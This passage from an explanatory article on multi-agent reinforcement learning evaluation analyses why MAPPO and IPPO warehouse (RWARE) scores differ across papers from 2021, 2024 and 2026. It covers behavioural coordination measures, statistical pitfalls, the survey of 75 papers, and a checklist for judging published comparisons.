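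In the forced-cooperation foraging task that Sun and Shi used, returns stayed low and fluctuated considerably for every method. Those teams had found rewards, so a random-policy check alone would not have explained their scores.

### Measuring how a team behaves

The four questions concern learning. A separate set of measurements describes what the trained team does, which is also useful when two teams have similar scores. *Coordination Matters* groups such measurements into four dimensions:

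- **Interference and redundancy:** agents obstruct one another or duplicate work.
- **Coordinated task completion:** joint behaviour produces progress on the task.
- **Participation and division of labour:** the useful work is spread across the team.
- **Coordination efficiency:** progress costs a certain amount of waiting, wasted action and delay.

The study's main test environment was STAT, the task-allocation simulator described earlier. Agents in STAT observe everything, never collide, and must finish any task they take, so the main thing they have to coordinate is which tasks to choose. If three agents choose the same task at once, this counts as one conflict and two agents forced to idle.

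The researchers trained nine algorithms, with five seeds each, on nine versions of STAT with three to nine agents and 6 to 100 tasks. One algorithm, a centralised form of DQN, needed too much computation to run on more than three versions. This left 276 pairs of algorithms trained on the same version. In 121 of these pairs, the mean returns were within 1% of each other. Of those 121, 38 differed at least twofold in forced idling, 31 differed at least twofold in conflicts, and nine differed at least fivefold in one or the other.

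So similar returns often went with different behaviour, but the counts are rough. A twofold ratio between two small numbers can be noise. In the smallest version, IPPO left 0.040 agents idle per decision and DQN left 0.093, a ratio of 2.3, yet the paper's test found no significant difference. MAPPO and IPPO also have identical results in seven of the nine versions, down to the last printed digit. Full observability might explain this, since both critics then have the same information, but the paper does not comment on it. In those seven versions, any gap between MAPPO and a third algorithm is counted again as a gap between IPPO and that algorithm.

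The measures used for LBF are more directly useful for diagnosis. A failed attempt to collect food can mean that too few agents were present, or that enough were present but some did not try to collect it. The study counts the second kind separately, as synchronisation failures. An evaluator should look at why the agents don't gather if most failures are of the first kind, and at their timing if most are synchronisation failures.

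### Blocked moves, idle robots and deliveries

For RWARE, the study recorded the following during tests:

- **Blocked moves:** the share of attempts to move forward that left the robot where it was.
- **Idle actions:** the share of all actions in which a robot chose to stay put.
- **Deliveries:** the number of individual rewards, counted before the program summed them for the team.
- **Steps per delivery:** the length of the episode divided by the number of deliveries.
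- **Division of deliveries:** the standard deviation of the robots' delivery counts divided by their mean. It is 0 if four robots deliver five shelves each and 1.73 if one robot delivers all 20.

In the small warehouse with four robots, MAPPO's robots were rarely blocked because they hardly did any work. They made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, against 2.71 for IPPO. Their blocked-move rate was 0.0016, against 0.0227 for IPPO, but this doesn't show that they were better at keeping out of each other's way. IPPO's robots may also have been blocked more because they carried shelves more often. By the study's definition, a loaded robot that tries to pass under another shelf makes a blocked move even if no other robot is near.

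MAPPO's robots stayed put 19% of the time on average, with a 95% interval of ±53 percentage points. One run in which the robots stood still about 95% of the time and four in which they almost never did would give nearly those figures. If that is what happened, most of the failed teams were turning, driving or lifting shelves to no purpose. An evaluator should look at the runs separately before describing MAPPO as passive.

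Steps per delivery is even more misleading, because the program logs a zero for each episode with no deliveries and includes those zeros in the average. If one episode in 12 contains a single delivery, it contributes 500 steps and the other 11 contribute nothing, for an average of about 42. Dividing total steps by total deliveries gives roughly 4,200 steps per delivery for MAPPO and 185 for IPPO, but the logged averages were 42.3 and 131.9, which make MAPPO look three times as efficient as IPPO. The researchers warn that a zero here does not mean efficiency and should be read alongside the number of deliveries. The measure of how deliveries are divided has the same flaw, since a team that delivers nothing gets a perfect score of 0.

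### From description to cause

An evaluator has to choose these measures by hand for every new task. *Coordination Matters* supplies the four dimensions but no procedure for turning them into counts, and acknowledges that this leaves room for judgement. An evaluator who picks the measures after seeing the results could find one that favours almost any algorithm, so it is safer to choose them beforehand, along with the rule for episodes in which nothing happens.

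Most of the study's comparisons also do not show causation. IPPO's team was blocked more often and delivered more, which does not mean that blocking robots increases deliveries. The exceptions are the experiments that changed one thing at a time, such as the conflict penalty experiment described earlier. In another, enlarging the grid slowed task completion without consistently increasing conflicts, while adding agents generally increased them.

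An evaluator can do the same in the warehouse. If a low-scoring team has many blocked moves, traffic may be the cause. The evaluator can test this by retraining the team in a version where robots can share a cell, with everything else unchanged. If returns stay low across enough seeds, traffic was not the main obstacle, and the evaluator can go back to the training record.

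## Judging published comparisons

A reader of someone else's paper has only the reported scores and conditions, without the training record that evaluators can use to trace a low score in their own experiments. For MAPPO in the tiny warehouse with two robots, three papers report returns that differ by a factor of six, and judging these results mostly means comparing the conditions.

### Three scores for one algorithm

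Papoudakis and colleagues reported a return of 21.16 in 2021. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (Daniel, de Kock and colleagues, 2024) reported 10.58, and *Coordination Matters* (2026) reported 3.40.

| Condition | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Original, version 1 | Jumanji port | Original, version 2 |
| Training steps | 40 million | 20 million | 40 million |
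| Tuning | Grid search on the tiny four-robot warehouse | 40 trials on this task | None, library settings |
| Seeds | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Scored checkpoint | Highest five-run mean of 41 tests | Final | Not stated for the warehouse |
| Episodes per test | 100 | 32 | Not stated |
| Actions during tests | Sampled from the policy | Not stated | Deterministic |
| Return, with 95% interval | 21.16 ± 1.50 | 10.58 (4.43 to 16.73) | 3.40 ± 5.12 |

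The 2021 and 2026 experiments are the easiest to compare because they share the original simulator, the training length and the number of seeds. Random variation between seeds can't explain the gap, since the 2026 interval ends at 8.52 and the 2021 interval starts at 19.66. The fix to request selection in version 2 should not change how often a team scores.

The choice of checkpoint explains little of the gap. Papoudakis and colleagues also averaged MAPPO's score over all 41 tests, including the early ones in which the team had learned little, and got 15.42. That average doesn't depend on picking the best test, and it is still more than four times the 2026 figure.

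Tuning is a more likely cause. The 2021 search changed several of MAPPO's hyperparameters from the library's defaults. The 2025 benchmark described earlier kept the defaults and, on the hard setting, got 2.91 with two robots, close to the 2026 result. But with four robots it got 17.1, while the 2026 study got only 4.70 on the normal setting, which should be easier. Default hyperparameters alone therefore don't explain the 2026 scores. The 2025 benchmark scored each run's best late policy, which would raise its figures somewhat.

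How the robots chose actions in tests could matter as much. A robot that always takes its most likely action can repeat a useless one until time runs out, as with QMIX in the 2025 benchmark, while one that samples its actions soon moves on. In the 2026 tests, MAPPO's two robots chose to stay still in only 2.3% of their actions, and the simulator blocked only 1% of their attempts to move forward, so if they did get stuck, they must have been turning, lifting and lowering shelves, or driving in circles.

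The two studies may not have differed in how they chose actions during tests. Papoudakis and colleagues sampled actions, and the 2026 experiments used their library. The 2026 researchers describe their evaluation as deterministic, which anyone can check in the code they released. Retesting the trained teams with both sampled and deterministic actions would also be quick, since 100 episodes with two robots take about 22 seconds at the simulation speed measured in 2021.

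The 2026 paper doesn't state whether the robots shared one network. In the 2021 experiments, MAPPO's average over training was 15.42 with a shared network and 10.39 with separate ones.

An experimenter could separate the effect of tuning from that of action selection with only two sets of training runs, one with the 2021 settings and one with the defaults, by testing every trained team with and without sampling. Ten runs per set would take 240 hours in total at the 2025 benchmark's speed of 12 hours per run.

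### The result from the port

The 2024 score is exactly half the 2021 score, but the experiments differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to one cause. In Jumanji's port, a collision ends the episode. Daniel and colleagues also trained for half as many steps and scored the final policy. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation for the lower score, because they tuned on the task itself, whereas the 2021 team tuned on a different warehouse.

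The shorter training could in principle explain the whole gap. If the average learning curve from 2021 never fell, the tests in its first half averaged at most the return at 20 million steps, and those in its second half averaged at most 21.16. Since all the tests together averaged 15.42, the return at 20 million steps must then have been at least 9.7. The true value was probably higher, but this lower limit is close to the 2024 figure of 10.58.

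Some indirect evidence suggests that the collision rule also had an effect. The best of the three algorithms that Daniel and colleagues tested scored 17.79 with two robots, 84% of MAPPO's 2021 result. With four robots in the same warehouse, the best score was 29.28, only 59% of the 2021 result. A rule that ends episodes after collisions should lower a larger team's score more. However, the comparison mixes different algorithms and training lengths, so it is only weak evidence that the rule caused the difference.

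### Reading the runs behind an interval

MAPPO's published 2024 interval of ±6.15 is wide for ten runs. Six runs at 17.6 deliveries and four at zero would give a mean of 10.6 and an interval of about ±5 to ±6.5, depending on the formula. Other sets of runs could produce the same figures, but this one fits well with the paper's results for the other two algorithms.

One of them, the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), chooses the agents' actions one after another, so each action can depend on those already chosen. The other, Multi-Agent Mamba (MAM), does the same with a network whose running time grows more slowly with team size. MAT scored 17.26 and MAM 17.79, both with narrow intervals. If the reconstruction is right, a successful MAPPO team delivers as many shelves as a MAT or MAM team, and MAPPO's mean is lower entirely because in some runs the team never learned the task. A developer who can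 train several teams and keep the best would then have little reason to switch from MAPPO.

MAT and MAM also use more information than MAPPO. Each robot's action depends on what the whole team observes, while a MAPPO robot acts on its own view of nine cells. Their higher scores in the four-robot warehouses therefore reflect both the different network and the shared observations.

The 2026 interval for two robots runs from −1.72 to 8.52, although the number of deliveries can't be negative. All three of MAPPO's warehouse intervals in that paper extend below zero, and none of IPPO's do. The printed widths fit the standard t-interval, which for five runs is the mean plus or minus 1.24 standard deviations. A negative lower end therefore means that the standard deviation was more than about 81% of the mean, so the results varied widely between runs.

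One run at 10.8 deliveries and four at 1.55 would give almost exactly the printed 3.40 ± 5.12. If the runs looked like that, none scored close to the mean, and a list of the five scores would have been more useful than the interval. A symmetric interval suits such uneven scores poorly, and cutting it off at zero would remove the impossible negative values without making the upper end any more accurate.

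Daniel and colleagues also measured directly, apparently by accident, how much seeds can change a score. They tested MAM in the small four-robot warehouse with different values of two size settings and reported the results in two tables. Both tables include the same pair of values with the same number of network parameters, but the mean return over ten runs is 9.72 in one and 11.35 in the other. That difference of 1.63 is well within chance, since its standard error is about 2.1. It is also larger than most of the differences between neighbouring settings in the two tables, so the evidence for choosing one small setting over another is weak. The gap between the 2021 and 2026 results for MAPPO is much larger, at almost 18 deliveries.

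### MAPPO and IPPO change places

A change of conditions that lowered every score equally would leave the ranking alone. With four robots, the ranking reversed.

| Warehouse | MAPPO, 2021 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2026 | IPPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 2 robots | 21.16 ± 1.50 | 20.22 ± 1.76 | 3.40 ± 5.12 | 2.72 ± 1.71 |
| Tiny, 4 robots | 49.42 ± 1.22 | 31.82 ± 10.71 | 4.70 ± 6.22 | 18.53 ± 12.70 |
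| Small, 4 robots | 27.00 ± 1.80 | 19.78 ± 3.12 | 0.12 ± 0.31 | 2.71 ± 1.89 |

MAPPO's lead in the 2021 study by Papoudakis and colleagues was solid under the study's conditions. The lead was significant in both four-robot warehouses, and MAPPO also led on the average over training, whether or not the robots shared a network. With separate networks in the tiny warehouse, the averages were 25.14 for MAPPO and 9.24 for IPPO.

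IPPO's lead in 2026 is less certain. The printed figures give p-values of about 0.04 in the tiny four-robot warehouse and 0.02 in the small one under Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads. Neither result remains significant after Holm's correction for testing three warehouses, and five uneven runs fit the test's assumptions poorly. Still, IPPO led in both, and MAPPO would need a good deal of bad luck to fall from 49 to 5.

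Both rankings could be correct for the settings used. In 2021, each algorithm ran with the settings that had worked best for it in a search. For IPPO, these included a recurrent network, which gives a robot a memory of earlier observations, and for MAPPO, a network without memory. In 2026, both ran with library defaults that had not been tuned for the warehouse and may suit IPPO better. The 2021 ranking is therefore more relevant to someone who has time to tune. Someone who plans to use the defaults has some reason to start with IPPO, though ten runs of each algorithm would be a better guide than either paper.

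The choice of tasks can also change how algorithms rank. In the 2026 figures, MAPPO has the higher mean in the two-robot warehouse, so using only that task would have reversed the ranking.

### Results that don't belong in the same table

A recent paper may mention RWARE but report scores that don't count deliveries. *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which some agents start earlier than others and leave behind information that later agents can use. Agents can use actions to gather evidence about possible tasks, and the score is task completion. Such a score can't be converted into deliveries per episode or compared with the results above.

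The comparison within the paper can still be informative. Qiao and colleagues added their training method, SPL, to several existing algorithms and tested it in warehouse tasks and simple navigation tasks. SPL raised mean task completion in all 60 comparisons, by 14.1% on average. But the comparisons reuse the same few algorithms and environments, so they provide far fewer than 60 independent confirmations. SPL also relies during training on knowing how the environment generates tasks and how reliable the agents' evidence is. A developer without that knowledge could not use the method as tested, and part of the gain may come from the extra information.

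### The survey of 75 papers

Disagreements like the one over MAPPO were common before these warehouse results appeared in 2024 and 2026. Gorsane and colleagues reviewed how 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning, published between 2016 and 2022, evaluated their algorithms. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many didn't report how often they tested the policies during training, or on how many episodes. About 40% of the papers from 2021 had no ablation study, which removes one part of a new method to test whether that part matters.

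QMIX was the most popular algorithm in the survey, so its scores were a natural way to check whether results agreed between papers. On MMM2, a battle map in the StarCraft challenge, they varied widely. Differences in game version and training length explained some of the variation. But scores still differed between papers that matched on these and every other reported detail, so the rest of the variation must come from chance or unreported details.

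Gorsane and colleagues then showed how the choice of maps can change a conclusion. They took the original data from the StarCraft challenge, with five runs each of QMIX, VDN, IQL and COMA on 14 maps. QMIX outperformed VDN over all 14, as the challenge's makers had reported. But on a selection typical of the time, with two easy, two medium and two hard maps, QMIX and VDN performed equally well, and VDN learned from less data.

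The researchers deliberately chose six of the 14 maps, one of 3,003 possible selections, to show that an ordinary-looking selection can remove a lead. They did not measure how often this happens. An author can also skew a comparison without being dishonest, by trying several maps and dropping those where "something went wrong" with the new method.

The two newer papers discussed here give a mixed picture of what has changed since the survey, and they are far too few to establish a trend. Daniel and colleagues used ten seeds, pooled the results with interquartile means and bootstrap intervals, and plotted performance profiles, much as the survey's protocol recommends. However, three of them had helped write that protocol, so their paper is little evidence of whether other groups have adopted it. *Coordination Matters* cites the survey and reports intervals throughout, and its code has been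 released, but it uses five seeds and leaves out several conditions.

### Are these benchmarks still worth using?

The most practical argument for them is that they take less time to simulate. In the timings that Papoudakis and colleagues made on a laptop processor, 40 million steps would take about five hours in the tiny two-robot warehouse and almost 28 in the slowest StarCraft battle. Simulation time depends mainly on the number of robots, so a larger warehouse takes no longer than a small one with the same number. But simulation is only part of training time, and a faster simulator improves the evidence only if experimenters use the time saved for more runs. Five seeds were standard in 2021 and were still in use in 2026.

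The warehouse also lets experimenters change the map, the team size or the number of requests while keeping everything else the same. The score has no fixed maximum, which is why Daniel and colleagues chose RWARE to test MAM's settings. On four of their seven foraging tasks, all three algorithms scored at least 0.98 out of 1, leaving almost no room for differences. But experimenters have this control only within one experiment, and different papers change different settings under the same name.

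A high score is also hard to get by luck. A random pair of robots makes roughly 0.05 deliveries per episode, so a team that makes 20 has learned the task. But that score is much weaker evidence that one algorithm is better than another, because luck still affects which training runs succeed.

Of these objections, the small number of tasks is the easiest to address. Most of the comparisons above use the same three warehouses, but the simulator has 240 named tasks, which combine its map sizes and request settings with teams of one to 20 robots. Testing on more of them would guard against a lucky selection. Because they all test similar skills, though, showing that an algorithm works on other kinds of problem requires a different environment, such as LBF with forced cooperation.

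Researchers can overfit to a benchmark by gradually adapting their methods to it, until progress on it no longer carries over to anything else. Gorsane and colleagues raised this concern about the StarCraft challenge, where by 2021 the best win rates on most of the popular maps were close to 100%. Warehouse scores have not levelled off in that way, and the low results with default settings suggest that nobody has yet built the solution into the standard tools. However, the 2021 settings came from a search on one of the three reported warehouses. An experimenter who tunes on one map can keep the others for the final comparison and should base the main conclusion on them.

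The objection that RWARE differs from real warehouses is harder to dismiss. Papoudakis and colleagues acknowledge that large maps with hundreds of robots still require considerable research. In the simulator, two to four robots move on a perfect grid, nothing breaks, and a near-collision causes a delay of one step. A benchmark can test learning from rare rewards without resembling a real warehouse, but the objection does count against any paper that presents a high RWARE score as evidence that its method is ready for logistics.

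### A checklist, with one paper as the example

The table applies seven questions to the MAPPO and IPPO warehouse results in *Coordination Matters*.

| Question | Answer for the 2026 warehouse results |
|---|---|
| Is the task fully specified? | Nearly. The paper gives task names, 500-step episodes and summed rewards, but not the exact software release. |
| Did the algorithms get equal training and tuning? | Yes: 40 million steps and no tuning for either. The exact settings are missing. |
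| How many training runs are there, and can a reader see each one? | Five per algorithm, with means and intervals only. |
| Which policy did the researchers score, and how? | Deterministic actions. The checkpoint and the number of test episodes are missing. |
| Would another selection of tasks change the ranking? | Yes. MAPPO leads with two robots and IPPO with four. |
| Do the scores agree with earlier ones on the same task? | No. They are far below those of 2021, and the paper does not discuss the gap. |
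| Does the main claim depend on the ranking? | No. |

The missing settings look like an oversight. The implementation appendix cites itself as the source of the exact configuration for each environment, but it lists selected values only for the value-based algorithms in the task-allocation tests. The released code may include these settings and the missing details about checkpoints and test episodes.

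The last question matters most here. The researchers were studying how to measure a team's behaviour, so it mattered little to them which algorithm delivered more shelves. Someone choosing between MAPPO and IPPO needs the answers to the other six questions, and those answers support only the narrow conclusion that, with library settings nobody had tuned for the warehouse, MAPPO did badly in all three tasks and IPPO did better in the two with four robots.
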